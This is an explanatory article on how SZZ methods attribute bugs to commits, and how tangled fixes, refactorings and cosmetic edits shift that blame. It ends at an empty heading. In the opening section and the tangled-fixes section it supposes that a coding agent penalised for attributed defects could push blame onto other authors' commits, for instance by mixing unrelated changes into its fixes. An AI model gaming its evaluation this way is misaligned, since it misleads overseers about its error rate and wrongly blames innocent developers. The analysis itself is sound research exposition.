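# How SZZ defect attribution can be shifted by tangled, split and refactoring commits

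## How does SZZ trace a bug fix back to the commit it blames?

SZZ is a family of methods for finding the change that put a bug into a computer program. An SZZ method starts from the change that fixed the bug, takes the lines that the fix removed, and looks up which earlier change wrote them. *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, a short workshop paper by Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), described the first version. *Automatic Identification of Bug-Introducing Changes* (Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2006) named it after those three authors' initials. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) reports that the 2005 paper has more than 1,300 citations and won the 2026 ACM SIGSOFT Impact Award, a prize in software engineering research.

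SZZ works from the edit history alone and never runs the program, so a change to that history can move the blame from one author to another without changing the bug. Such shifts introduce errors into researchers' statistics. If a company trained a coding agent (an AI system that writes and commits code) with a penalty for each later bug traced to its commits, the agent could lower its penalty either by writing fewer bugs or by causing the trace to end at somebody else's commit.

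### Commits, diffs and line blame

Programmers keep their source code in a repository, which stores every past version of every file. A commit is one recorded set of changes, with an author, a date and a message describing them. Comparing the versions before and after a commit gives a diff, the list of lines removed and lines added. A change to a single character appears in a diff as the removal of the old line and the addition of a new one, a pair that the SZZ literature calls a modified line.

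SZZ depends on line blame, a query that returns the commit that last changed each line in a given version of a file, along with the commit's author and date. The command is `git blame` in git and `annotate` in the older version-control systems CVS and Subversion. Line blame finds the most recent change to a line's text, but does not show whether that change altered what the line does.

Many projects add commits to the main codebase through pull requests, which are proposed groups of commits that colleagues review and merge as a unit. Basic SZZ blames single commits regardless of this grouping, though *SZZ in the Time of Pull Requests* (2022) also considers a form that blames whole sets of commits.

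A small invented history shows how these pieces fit together. In January Ana's commit A creates a file of ten lines, `billing.py`, that adds up an invoice. In February a coding agent's commit B inserts one line that charges a late fee. The company wants the fee to apply at 30 days or more, but the agent's condition tests for more than 30 days. In March Ben's commit C adds six lines that word a reminder letter. Line blame on the resulting file of 17 lines gives, in part:

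```
line  commit  author  text
   7  A       Ana         days_late = (today - invoice.due_date).days
   8  B       agent       if days_late > 30: total += LATE_FEE
   9  A       Ana         return total
  12  C       Ben     def reminder_text(invoice):
```

In April an accountant files a bug report, because an invoice exactly 30 days late carried no fee. Ana's fix commit F then has this diff:

```
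-     if days_late > 30: total += LATE_FEE
+     if days_late >= 30: total += LATE_FEE
```

The fix removes only line 8. Line blame on the version just before the fix traces that line to commit B, which is older than the bug report, so basic SZZ blames B. This is correct because the agent wrote the faulty condition, and neither Ana's other lines nor Ben's contributed to the bug.

### The basic rule, step by step

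The first step is to find the commits that fix bugs. Śliwerski and colleagues worked with the histories of Eclipse, a programming environment, and Mozilla, the browser project. CVS recorded changes file by file, so they first reassembled commits by grouping changes that the same developer made at nearly the same time with the same message. They then searched the messages for numbers that might refer to reports in the project's bug tracker, the database where users and developers file and discuss bugs.

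Śliwerski and colleagues gave each possible link between a commit and a bug report two scores. The syntactic score, from 0 to 2, rose by one if the commit message gave the bug number in a form such as "bug 53784", and by one if the message contained a keyword such as "fixed" or "patch" or consisted only of numbers. The semantic score, from 0 to 4, depended on the report itself and rose by one for each of these conditions: developers had at some time marked the bug as fixed, the message repeated the report's short description, the commit's author was the person assigned to the bug, and a file in the commit also appeared among the report's attachments. They kept a link if its semantic score was at least 2, or if both scores were at least 1.

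The message "Updated copyrights to 2004" scores zero on both measures. A typo can also make SZZ miss a real fix. One Eclipse developer apparently typed bug number 53784 instead of 53284, so the link got a semantic score of 0 instead of 3. Even before SZZ discarded low-scoring links, the links covered only 47% of the fixed bugs in Eclipse and 55% in Mozilla. SZZ could not blame any commit for the other bugs because it had no fix commit to start from.

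In many projects, linking a fix to a bug tracker is even harder. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, confirmed 1,930 bug fixes by hand and found that only 212 of them mentioned a valid bug report. They had first selected commits by keywords alone, requiring each message to contain "fix" or "solve" together with a word such as "bug", "problem" or "error". Keyword matching and tracker labels both include commits that don't fix a bug. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, cite a finding that about half of the commits SZZ identifies as bug fixes are not bug fixes, because developers often label improvements as bugs.

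The tracing itself is short. In git, as Lyu and colleagues describe it, `git show` lists the lines that the fix deleted or modified, and `git blame` finds the most recent earlier commit to touch each of them. The query has to run on the version before the fix, since the old lines no longer exist afterwards. Let R(F) be the set of lines in that earlier version that the fix F removes or modifies, and let blame(ℓ) be the commit that last changed line ℓ there. The candidates are then

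SZZ(F) = { blame(ℓ) : ℓ ∈ R(F) },

the union of the line-blame results over all the removed lines. In the running example R(F) contains only line 8, and SZZ(F) = {B}.

The formula has no weights, so a commit that last touched one removed line enters the set on the same terms as a commit that last touched fifty. Every removed line counts, regardless of why it was removed. If a fix removes no lines, R(F) is empty and so is the set of candidates.

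*A Framework for Evaluating the Results of the SZZ Approach* (da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues, 2017) describes a real fix similar to Ana's, for the bug OPENJPA-68 in the Java database library OpenJPA. A condition compared a name with "openjpa/enhance/PersistenceCapable", but the correct text began with "org/apache/". The fix, change 468455, replaced line 201 of one file. Running `annotate` on the version before the fix showed that change 425473 had added the line with the wrong name.

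The last step uses the date of the bug report, because a commit made after the report cannot have caused the reported failure. In Śliwerski and colleagues' worked example, revision 1.18 of a file fixes a bug by changing lines 20 and 40 and deleting line 60. Annotating revision 1.17 gives three candidate commits, from 12 February, 23 May and 10 June 2003. The bug was reported on 3 April, which casts doubt on the second and third.

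The 2005 rule kept two kinds of candidate commits made after the bug was reported. It kept a commit that was itself a fix, because it might have been a first, incomplete repair of the same bug. It also kept a commit that the method had linked to another bug reported after that commit. It discarded the rest, which the paper calls "hard suspects". Later accounts often simplify this rule, and Rosa and colleagues describe basic SZZ as ignoring every candidate newer than the bug report.

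Git complicates the filter because it stores two dates for each commit. The author date records when somebody first made the change. The commit date changes whenever somebody rewrites the commit, for instance by rebasing it (replaying it on top of newer work). *A comprehensive evaluation of SZZ Variants through a developer-informed oracle*, an extended study by Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2023), used the author date. With the commit date, a commit written before the bug report and rebased after it would look too recent to have introduced the bug. The filter cannot run on the many fixes that name no bug report, because there is no report date to compare.

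SZZ relies on the assumption that the lines repaired in a fix were the faulty ones and that the last change to those lines introduced the fault. Kim and colleagues state the first half, that the deleted or modified code in a fix is the location of the bug. Lyu and colleagues state the premise as "a bug-inducing change adds lines that are later removed by a fix."

Ana's fix satisfies the assumption completely, but many real fixes do not. Risse and Böhme give the case of a commit that introduces a function without checking its inputs, where the natural repair is to add a check. If the fix only adds lines, SZZ returns nothing. Researchers call such a fix a ghost commit, meaning one that line blame cannot connect to its counterpart. If the fix also deletes a line, SZZ blames the last person to touch that line, who may have had no part in the omission. Other bugs come from problems in outside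 software that a program depends on, and Rosa and colleagues count these among the bugs that SZZ cannot trace.

### The variants

Most later versions keep the core rule but change which lines they trace or which candidates they discard. AG-SZZ, from Kim and colleagues, ignores changes to comments, blank lines and formatting. AG stands for annotation graph, which links each line to the line or lines it came from in the previous version of the file. Plain CVS annotation gave a line's revision and author but not its old position, so it could not show which function the line had belonged to at the time.

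MA-SZZ, from da Costa and colleagues, also discards meta-changes. These are commits that copy code from one branch (a parallel line of development) to another, merge branches, or alter file properties such as line-ending settings. In *The Impact of Refactoring Changes on the SZZ Algorithm*, Campos Neto, da Costa and Kulesza (2018) proposed RA-SZZ, which disregards refactoring, meaning changes that restructure code without altering its behaviour.

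Two further variants choose a single commit from the candidates. R-SZZ takes the most recent one, and L-SZZ takes the one with the most changed lines. Both come from Davies, Roper and Wood, in *Comparing text-based and dependence-based approaches for determining the origins of bugs*.

An example from da Costa and colleagues shows how most of these rules differ. Change 1 adds an age check for a film that tests for "over 18" when it should test for "18 or over". Change 2 adds some comments and a loyalty discount at the wrong rate. Change 3 copies the code to another branch. Change 4 fixes both the age check and the discount, and removes a comment.

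Basic SZZ traces the comment as if it were part of the fault. AG-SZZ skips the comment but wrongly blames change 3, the copy. MA-SZZ correctly blames changes 1 and 2. L-SZZ keeps only change 1, the larger of the two when comments aren't counted, while R-SZZ keeps only change 2, the later one. Always returning one commit avoids a long list of wrongly blamed commits, but here it misses one of the two that introduced the fault.

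Each variant returns B for Ana's fix, because B is the only candidate and is a genuine change to working code.

The same variant name can refer to different implementations. Davies and colleagues built their two selection rules on AG-SZZ, while da Costa and colleagues and Rosa and colleagues built theirs on MA-SZZ. A published result for "R-SZZ" may therefore come from a version that filters out meta-changes, which the original did not do. Rosa and colleagues' version of basic SZZ leaves out the date filter by default because few of their fixes named a bug report.

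More recent methods use a large language model for part of the work. In the first stage of Risse and Böhme's SZZ-Agent, for example, basic SZZ supplies the candidate commits. The model then reads the fix and each candidate, and either picks the earliest commit that introduced the bug or rejects them all.

### Scoring a method, and what people do with the labels

Testing any of these methods takes an oracle, a set of fixes whose bug-introducing commits are taken as known. Let T be the set of commits that the oracle lists as guilty and S the set that the method names. Three measures are standard:

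- precision = |S ∩ T| / |S|, the share of the blamed commits that are guilty
- recall = |S ∩ T| / |T|, the share of the guilty commits that the method blames
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two

For Ana's fix, T = {B}. Basic SZZ returns {B}, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 1. A method that returned both B and C would have a recall of 1, a precision of 1/2 and an F1 of 2/3. A method that returned only C would have a precision and recall of zero. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and lies closer to the lower of the two, so a method cannot reach a high F1 by returning nearly every commit or by returning a commit only in the easiest cases.

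Studies differ in how they combine results across fixes. Risse and Böhme compute precision and recall for each fix, average them, and calculate F1 from the averages. Rosa and colleagues pool all the fixes in the oracle before computing precision and recall, so a few fixes with very long candidate lists can lower the overall precision. In their tests of one tool, three fixes produced 72 blamed commits, of which three were correct. Scores from the two kinds of study are not directly comparable.

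SZZ was first used to describe the commits it blamed. Śliwerski and colleagues found that commits that later needed a fix were larger, touching 7.5 files on average in Eclipse, against 2.6 for the others. They also found that file changes made on Fridays were the most likely to lead to a fix, at 12.2% in Eclipse and 46.2% in Mozilla, against 11.4% and 41.5% over the whole week. They did not measure how often the blamed commits had actually introduced the bugs. Kim and colleagues added other questions to study with the labels, such as how long a bug stays in the code before its repair and which authors introduce the most bugs.

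Researchers came to use these labels widely for defect prediction. They mark past commits as bug-introducing or clean, train a model on them, and use the model to flag risky new commits before they enter the code. According to a count that Lyu and colleagues cite, 8 of the 15 public defect prediction datasets in August 2019 took their ground truth from basic SZZ. Rosa and colleagues write in their 2023 study that the main use of SZZ in industry is to evaluate methods for preventing defects.

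Security teams need to know which commit introduced a flaw so they can tell which users have to update. A release is vulnerable if it contains that commit and lacks the one that fixed the flaw. Researchers have used SZZ in this way to work out the correct version information for entries in the US National Vulnerability Database.

Researchers also publish SZZ labels for others to use. Lenarduzzi, Saarimäki and Taibi (2019) ran SZZ on 33 Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation and released the results, with measurements of code quality, in *The Technical Debt Dataset*. They applied the algorithm without filtering, so a commit that only reformatted a line can carry the same fault-inducing label as the commit that broke it.

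## What happens to blame when a commit mixes unrelated changes?

Basic SZZ traces every line that a bug-fixing commit removes, whether or not the line is related to the bug. Developers often combine unrelated changes in one commit, for example by renaming a variable or finishing a small feature while fixing a bug. Researchers call this a tangled commit.

If a bug fix is tangled with unrelated changes, SZZ also traces the unrelated lines and blames the commits that last changed them. Line blame still finds a bug-introducing commit that is tangled, but a method that filters out multi-purpose commits will then discard it.

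### Tangled fixes

Suppose that Ana's fix F does a second job. Besides correcting the late-fee condition, she renames the variable `invoice` to `bill`. The old name appears on two of A's lines and four of C's. Part of the diff now reads:

```
-     days_late = (today - invoice.due_date).days
-     if days_late > 30: total += LATE_FEE
+     days_late = (today - bill.due_date).days
+     if days_late >= 30: total += LATE_FEE
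```

The fix removes two lines from A, one from B and four from C, so SZZ(F) = {A, B, C}. The date filter keeps all three commits because they are older than the accountant's April report. AG-SZZ keeps them too, since a new variable name is neither a comment nor a formatting change.

| Method | Commits blamed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic SZZ, original fix | B | 1 | 1 |
| Basic SZZ, tangled fix | A, B, C | 1/3 | 1 |
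| R-SZZ, tangled fix | C | 0 | 0 |
| L-SZZ, tangled fix | A | 0 | 0 |

R-SZZ picks C, which Ben wrote in March, because it is the most recent of the three commits. L-SZZ picks A because it is the largest, at ten lines. Each method blames an innocent person instead of the agent, although the agent's mistake and Ana's fix have not changed.

Dividing the blame evenly among the removed lines does not solve the problem. It would give B 1/7 of the blame, A 2/7 and C 4/7, whereas B received all of it with the original fix. In general, if a fix removes k faulty lines and m unrelated ones, the commits that introduced the faulty lines receive k/(k + m) of the blame, which falls as m grows.

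The precision of basic SZZ depends instead on how many different commits wrote the unrelated lines. If all six renamed lines had come from A, the method would have blamed A and B, for a precision of 1/2. Unrelated lines that a fix only adds don't lower precision, because SZZ doesn't trace added lines. The calculation is the same whoever writes the fix, so an agent penalised for defects attributed to it has a reason to mix unrelated changes into its own fixes.

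### Tangled bug-introducing commits

Now suppose that F is the original one-line fix and that commit B is tangled. In that one commit, made in February, the agent added the late-fee line, reorganised another file and wrote an export feature. Basic SZZ still correctly traces line 8 to B, so tangling in the bug-introducing commit does not by itself move blame to another author.

Filtering causes the error. A commit that changed many lines was often the last to change lines that later fixes remove, so SZZ wrongly lists it as a candidate more often than it does a small commit. Discarding tangled commits avoids some of these false positives, but it also discards B, which leaves no candidates and reduces recall from 1 to 0. Lyu and colleagues call such a loss a filtering ghost. Their study of the Linux kernel lists the discarding of tangled commits as one cause but does not examine it further.

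L-SZZ has the opposite bias. If B had changed 50 lines instead of one, L-SZZ would correctly pick B even after Ana's tangled fix, but only because B would then be the largest candidate, which is unrelated to the bug.

When SZZ correctly blames a tangled commit for a defect, the label still covers every change in the commit. A model trained on that label learns from the harmless changes as well as the faulty one. *Atomizer* (Zhu, Tian et al., 2026) describes a commit in the Pulumi project that spanned 24 files and 131 regions and combined bug fixes, new features and support updates. Developers who want to undo one part of that commit risk undoing a security fix as well.

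### How common tangling is

Herzig and Zeller made the first large count of tangled commits in *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* (2013). They manually classified over 7,000 commits from five open-source Java projects (ArgoUML, Google Web Toolkit, Jaxen, JRuby and XStream), each with more than 50 months of history. They considered only commits whose messages referred to a resolved issue report, because an outsider can hardly tell what a change was for without one.

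They called a commit tangled only if they had no doubt that it did more than one job. The message often showed this by naming two reports or adding a remark such as "Also contains some formatting and cleanup." They called a commit atomic only if they were equally sure that it served a single purpose, and they left the rest undecided.

Of 3,047 bug-fixing commits, the study classified 298 as tangled and 251 as atomic, and could not decide on the other 2,498. The tangled share ranged from 7% in JRuby to 20% in ArgoUML. These shares are lower bounds because they count every undecided commit as untangled. Of all the tangled commits the study found, 73% combined just two tasks.

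Herzig and Zeller then measured how tangling affects the number of bugs attributed to each file. They first assigned each bug to every file in its fix commit, then only to the files in the part that an algorithm had separated out as the fix. The two counts differed for an average of 16.6% of source files, ranging from 10% to 38% across projects. Between 6% and 50% of the files ranked as most defect-prone dropped out of that group after untangling.

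Those figures depend on the algorithm's accuracy and on a rule of thumb that, when a commit mixed a fix with other work, the smallest group of changes was the fix. They concern the number of bugs per file. The study did not run SZZ, so it gives no rate of wrongly blamed commits.

Later estimates of tangling vary with what the researchers counted. *A fine-grained data set and analysis of tangling in bug fixing commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2022) reviews several of them. Nguyen and colleagues (2013) found 297 tangled commits among 1,296 bug fixes. Kochhar and colleagues (2014) counted file changes instead, and found that 28% of those in a sample of fixes did nothing to correct the bug. Mills and colleagues (2020) put that share at 50%, but they treated all added code as tangled, and Herbold and colleagues think the true figure in that data lies between 32% and 50%.

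In *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning*, Hou, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured tangling among commits in general, using random samples from two C# projects. Two of the researchers labelled each commit independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They found that 32% of 374 commits were tangled in one project and 36% of 360 in the other.

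Herbold and colleagues recruited other researchers to label each of the 289,904 changed lines in 3,498 commits, which fixed 2,328 bugs in 28 Java projects. Four people labelled each line as part of the fix or as something else, such as a test, documentation, whitespace, a refactoring or an unrelated improvement. They accepted a label if at least three of the four agreed.

"A Fine-Grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits" estimates that only 17% to 32% of all changes in bug-fixing commits modify the source code to correct the fault. In production code, which excludes tests and documentation, the share rises to between 66% and 87%. Much of the mixing is therefore good practice, such as adding a test with a fix. An SZZ tool can avoid much of it by skipping test and documentation files, but 13% to 34% of the remaining production changes are still unrelated to the fix.

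These shares do not directly give the number of wrongly blamed commits, because they cover all changed lines, while SZZ traces only the removed ones, and because several unrelated lines may come from a single earlier commit. Herbold and colleagues estimate that without manual untangling, between 3% and 47% of data is noisy, depending on how the data is used.

The four participants who labeled each line reached no agreement on 14.3% of the lines in production files, mostly because they differed on whether a change belonged to the fix. An automatic tool therefore has no certain answer to recover for those lines.

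### Tangling in AI agents' work

Coding agents can produce large mixed changes in a single session. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that nearly 40% of the agents' pull requests it studied combined multiple tasks, and that "too large" was among the top three reasons for rejecting them. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' and humans' pull requests differed most clearly in how the work was divided into commits and how many files it touched, and relatively little in the number of lines.

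*Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 131 finished patches that an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for 100 Python repositories. The median patch changed seven files, adding 350 lines and deleting 26. The paper's tool split the patches into a median of eight commits each and left fewer than 1% unsplit.

None of these numbers measures how often commits are tangled. A pull request that covers three tasks may contain three clean commits, though they become one tangled commit if the project squashes (combines) them before merging. The 131 patches each accumulated over several rounds of development, and the figure of eight partly reflects how finely the tool divides them. The evidence suggests that agents' changes are often mixed, but it doesn't show whether agents tangle single commits more than people do.

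### How untangling tools divide a commit

An untangling tool sorts a commit's changes into groups, ideally one for each purpose. For Ana's tangled fix, a perfect tool would put line 8 in one group and the six renamed lines in another. SZZ could then trace line 8 alone and return {B}.

Herzig and Zeller built an early tool of this kind. It breaks a commit into small operations, each of which adds or deletes a method call or a method definition. For every pair of operations, several "confidence voters" each give a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the two are to belong together. The voters consider

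- how many lines apart the operations are in a file
- how far apart their files are in the package structure
- how closely the methods call one another
- how often the files have changed together in the past
- whether the operations use the same variable.

The tool combines the scores, merges the pair with the highest result, and repeats this until it reaches a set number of groups.

To test the tool, Herzig and Zeller merged atomic commits into artificial tangles, so they knew which changes belonged together. They also gave the tool the number of groups to make. It placed about 80% of the operations correctly when two commits were mixed, 66% for three and 58% for four. They point out that no tool can be perfect, because deciding in general whether two changes are unrelated is as hard as the halting problem, which no program can solve.

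Other tools used examples to learn which features indicate that changes are related. Later tools, such as UTango and HD-GNN, represented a commit as a graph of statements joined by their dependencies and trained neural networks to group related statements. Shared variables and calls are useful evidence that changes are related, but they do not show why a change was made.

Zhu and colleagues show how this goes wrong with a commit from the shadow-maint project. One edit removes the qualifier `const` from the declaration of the variable `pw` to stop a compiler warning. Another corrects a mistyped function name on a line that uses `pw`. Tools that rely on structure wrongly group the two edits because they share the variable. Ana's fix would cause the same error because line 7 computes `days_late` and line 8 tests it. A tool that grouped both lines as the fix would lead SZZ to blame A as well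 as B.

Related edits can also have no dependency between them. Hou and colleagues describe a change to an Elasticsearch test that creates an index in one loop, queries it in a second and deletes it in a third. The three edits serve one purpose, but no data passes between them, so a tool can't tell from a dependency graph that they belong together.

Language models can use the meaning of names and statements. In Zhu and colleagues' tool, a model describes what each edit changes, what effect it has and why the developer made it. It then groups edits with matching purposes, and a review step sends back any group that contains an outlier. In Hou and colleagues' tool, ColaUntangle, one model instance looks for explicit dependencies, another looks for similarities of meaning, and a third reconciles their answers over at most three rounds.

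Untangling tools are usually scored by the share of changed statements they put in the right group. On the standard tests, ColaUntangle reaches 72% for C# and 69% for Java, the best results in these comparisons. HD-GNN reaches 50% and 38%, and DeepSeek-V3 with a single prompt reaches 60% and 59%. Zhu and colleagues report 57% on the C# set with GPT-4o. On a small set of real commits that expert developers annotated, their tool scored 61.6% for C# and 64.7% for Java.

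The standard tests use artificial tangles, 1,612 in C# and over 14,000 in Java, which may be easier than real ones. For *AtomicCommitBench*, Lin, Zhou and Li (2026) collected 800 real sequences of two to eight consecutive commits by the same developer, from ten Python projects, and squashed each into one change. They also built artificial tangles from unrelated sequences with the same numbers of commits.

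The adjusted Rand index measures how closely a grouping matches the developer's own commits, with about 0 for random grouping and 1 for an exact match. On this index, a simple tool that groups changes by the words they share scored 0.333 higher on the artificial tangles than on the real ones. Edits from one working session tend to touch the same files and use the same names, so the boundaries between them are harder to see.

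The best agent that Lin and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex tool, scored 0.46 on the real changes, compared with 0.34 for making one group per file. A good split can still score low, because developers can reasonably divide the same work in different ways. However, one recurring error was grouping together unrelated edits in the same file, the error that would matter for Ana's fix.

Lin and colleagues had the agents sort hunks, which are unbroken blocks of changed lines. Lines 7 and 8 of her fix are adjacent, so they form a single hunk, and a tool that sorts whole hunks cannot separate them. Such mixed hunks seem to be uncommon, since 97.7% of hunks in the 800 changes drew all their lines from one commit.

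Splitting a change can also leave versions of the program that do not run. Jiang and colleagues found at least one such version in 20.6% to 37.4% of the histories that four other methods produced. Their tool tries to load the project's tests after each commit, and reorders, regroups or merges commits when that fails.

When the code runs at every commit in a history, another way to locate a fault is `git bisect`, which runs a failing test on intermediate versions to find the commit where it began to fail. Jiang and colleagues gave other agents the split history and the commit found by this search, and asked them to repair the bug. The share of successful attempts rose from 26.9% to 31.3% for one model and from 30.8% to 36.0% for another. Of four further models, tested on fewer bugs, two improved, one stayed the same and one did slightly worse. The experiment did not measure how often the commit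 found by the search had introduced the bug.

### Choosing which parts of a fix to trace

SZZ requires only the right removed lines to trace, not a full division of the fix. Developers sometimes leave clues about which lines those are when they discuss a bug. Rani, Petrulio and Bacchelli tested whether the files named in a discussion could serve as a filter in *On Refining the SZZ Algorithm with Bug Discussion Data*.

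The study used 12,472 bug reports from Mozilla, whose developers have recorded since 2019 which earlier piece of work caused a bug. About three quarters of the bug discussions named at least one file. In a sample of 369 of these discussions, 240 had file names in crash reports or system logs, so the names did not always come from somebody's diagnosis. Before SZZ runs, the filter drops any file in the fix that the discussion doesn't mention.

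On a sample of 620 bugs, the filter reduced basic SZZ's candidates from 1,383 to 1,056, removing 305 incorrect ones and 22 correct ones. Precision rose from 0.17 to 0.21, recall fell from 0.45 to 0.41, and F1 rose from 0.25 to 0.28. L-SZZ gained three points of precision without losing recall. For R-SZZ, a small gain in precision offset a small loss of recall, leaving F1 at 0.35.

The gain is modest, since about four in five of the commits blamed by basic SZZ were still blamed wrongly. It may also be somewhat overestimated, because when a discussion named none of the files in the fix, Rani and colleagues ran SZZ on files taken from the developers' record of the right answer, which would not exist in normal use. The method keeps or drops whole files, so it cannot help with Ana's fix, where all seven removed lines are in `billing.py`.

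Some newer methods choose individual lines to trace. Neural-SZZ, as Risse and Böhme describe it, uses a neural network to rank the deleted lines by relevance to the bug and traces only the top-ranked ones. Such a method could return B alone for the tangled fix if it ranked line 8 first.

*LLM4SZZ* (2025) uses a language model to infer the cause of the bug from the fix and select the faulty statements. In an example from Linux, tracing the two selected lines led to two earlier commits. The model rejected one because it had only changed an argument in a logging call, which was unrelated to the bug. Large fixes are harder for the model, so *LLM4SZZ* recommends removing irrelevant files before the model looks for the faulty statements.

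## How do cosmetic edits and refactorings change which commit is blamed?

Line blame shows only the last change to a line's text, so SZZ blames the wrong commit if somebody tidies a faulty line before anyone reports the bug. This can happen through cosmetic edits to whitespace, layout or comments, or through refactorings such as renaming a variable or moving a function.

Several SZZ variants try to filter out these edits. The filters remove some wrongly blamed commits, but in recent tests on Java code, the variants with the most filters scored well below basic SZZ.

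### A harmless edit to the faulty line

Suppose that late in March Ben makes a commit D that rewrites line 8 in `billing.py` without changing its behaviour, so the condition still tests for more than 30 days. Ana's one-line fix in April then removes that line. Because D was the last commit to change it, basic SZZ returns {D}, and its precision and recall both fall from 1 to 0. The date filter keeps D because Ben made it before the accountant's report. R-SZZ and L-SZZ also return D because it is the only candidate.

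The `git blame` command has options for looking past such edits. According to Git's manual, `-w` ignores whitespace when comparing versions of a file. The option `-M` detects lines that a commit moved or copied within a file, and `-C` extends the search to other files changed in the same commit. Users can also have Git skip particular commits, by naming one with `--ignore-rev` or listing several in a file. The commit that Git reports for line 8 depends on the option and on what Ben did:

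| What D does | Plain line blame | `-w` | `-M` and `-C` | D on a skip list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-indents the line | D | B | D | B |
| Renames `days_late` | D | D | D | B |
| Moves the line within the file | D | D | B | uncertain |
| Moves the line alone to another file | D | D | D | uncertain |
| Renames the whole file | B | B | B | B |

Ignoring whitespace helps only if the line breaks stay the same. If Ben splits line 8 in two, with the condition on one line and the charge on the next, neither new line matches the old one and Git still reports D. Ignoring whitespace can also hide the commit that introduced a bug. In Python, indentation determines which block a line belongs to, so a commit that changes only indentation can introduce a bug.

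By default, Git needs at least 20 letters and digits to recognise a move within a file and 40 to recognise one between files. Line 8 has 24, so Git can follow it within `billing.py` but not into another file. If Ben moves lines 7 and 8 together, they have 55, so Git can follow both into another file.

With a skip list, Git has to infer which earlier line corresponds to the current one. This is easy when Ben has re-indented or renamed something in place. If he has moved the line, the old text is elsewhere in the file or in another file. Git may then report the commit behind a nearby line, or find no earlier commit and leave the line attributed to D.

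Reverting a change can also alter which commit last touched a line. Rosa and colleagues describe a fix in the `xkb-switch` project whose author named the commit that had introduced the bug. Line blame returned a different commit, which had restored old code by reverting an earlier change. Running line blame again from the version before the revert found the right commit.

### Filters for layout, comments and merges

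AG-SZZ was the first variant to address the problem, by ignoring changes to comments and formatting. If commit D only re-indents line 8, AG-SZZ skips it and blames commit B, but if D renames a variable on that line, AG-SZZ blames D.

Ignoring comments sometimes removes useful evidence. *SZZ in the Time of Pull Requests* examined the bugs in Mozilla's records that only one SZZ variant traced correctly. Basic SZZ often succeeded alone because the fix had changed a comment, and running blame on that comment led to the commit that introduced the bug. The other variants had discarded the comment before tracing.

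*SZZ in the Time of Pull Requests* also found that AG-SZZ sometimes misclassified the bug-introducing commit as a refactoring. In Mozilla bug 1668755, that commit modified more than 150 lines of a file. AG-SZZ treated it as a refactoring, traced further back, and wrongly blamed the commit in which the file first appeared. The study found no special cases in which AG-SZZ outperformed the other variants.

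MA-SZZ also skips meta-changes such as merges. On Rosa and colleagues' 1,115 fixes, without the date filter, it found more of the bug-introducing commits than AG-SZZ (recall of 0.64 against 0.60) but also wrongly blamed more commits (precision of 0.36 against 0.45).

### Tracing past refactorings

RA-SZZ extends MA-SZZ with a program that detects refactorings. For this, Campos Neto and colleagues used RefDiff, which builds a syntax tree for a file before and after each change, matches the modified parts, and applies heuristics to recognise refactorings such as moving a class or renaming a method.

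RA-SZZ runs the refactoring detector on the fix and drops any removed line that belongs to a refactoring. In the tangled fix where Ana also renamed `invoice`, this would leave only line 8 to trace, if the detector recognised the rename.

Each time RA-SZZ reaches a change that the detector classifies as a refactoring, it recovers the line's earlier file path or text and continues back through the history from there. It stops at the first change that the detector does not classify as a refactoring. If D renamed `days_late`, RA-SZZ would ideally continue from D to B.

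The trace can pass through many revisions. For bug HBASE-1607 in the Apache database HBase, MA-SZZ blamed a commit that had renamed the class `HStore` to `Store`. RA-SZZ continued through 96 revisions to a commit that had moved the class, then through 16 more before blaming an older commit.

Campos Neto and colleagues measured how much refactoring affects SZZ in ten Apache projects. Their data covered 31,518 bug reports, 64,855 fixing changes and 20,298 changes that MA-SZZ had blamed. RefDiff classified 30,562 of the 468,840 blamed lines (6.5%) as refactorings, and the share ranged from 2.5% to 11.2% across projects. Refactoring was more common in the fixes, where it accounted for 19.9% of the removed or modified lines.

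The 6.5% figure is a lower bound because RefDiff recognises only 13 of the 63 kinds of refactoring in Martin Fowler's standard catalogue. About half of the blamed lines came from HBase, so it strongly influences the overall percentages.

RA-SZZ flagged 20.8% fewer lines than MA-SZZ. Campos Neto and colleagues count the reduction as false positives removed, but they had no oracle to check this against. They assumed RA-SZZ was more accurate wherever it detected a refactoring, and acknowledged that tracing further back could add new false positives.

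RA-SZZ traced only 41% of the refactored lines further back. Campos Neto and colleagues examined 365 of the remaining lines by hand. About half had no earlier line to find, for example because the refactoring had added a parameter. RA-SZZ should have traced the other 47.95% further back. Some of these lines had undergone several refactorings at once, and in others the detector had missed a change such as a renamed variable, an unnecessary pair of braces or a different style of loop.

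The share of lines affected can understate the effect on commits, because a single reorganisation can be the last commit to touch thousands of lines and so be blamed for many unrelated bugs. In *SZZ Unleashed-RA-C*, Pokropiński, Gąsiorek and colleagues (2022) ran the OpenSZZ tool on the Apache project commons-bcel, and it reported 249 bug-introducing commits. After they discarded major refactoring commits and others wrongly matched to at least ten fixes, 24 remained.

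Variants that select a single candidate can also blame large refactorings. At Mozilla, R-SZZ often chose a refactoring made after the bug-introducing commit because it selects the most recent candidate. L-SZZ sometimes chose a refactoring because it had changed the most lines.

### Skip lists in practice

Developers can identify a project's large refactorings by hand instead of relying on a detector. Mozilla's developers keep a list of such commits, and *SZZ in the Time of Pull Requests* tested the list with PyDriller, a tool that can exclude listed commits from basic SZZ.

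The list made almost no difference. Across 5,348 links between bugs and the work that caused them, recall was 0.48 with the list and 0.49 for basic SZZ without it, and precision was 0.19 for both. The developers had listed only some of their refactorings, so PyDriller still blamed large commits unrelated to the bug. But it traced some bugs that every other variant missed, often in code that had been cosmetically changed several times.

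The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the list, because PyDriller also misclassified some C and C++ instructions, such as `#ifdef`, as comments. A longer list could also make SZZ miss the commits that introduced bugs, because some of Mozilla's bugs originated in large refactoring commits and skipping a commit excludes every line it changed.

### The choice of diff algorithm

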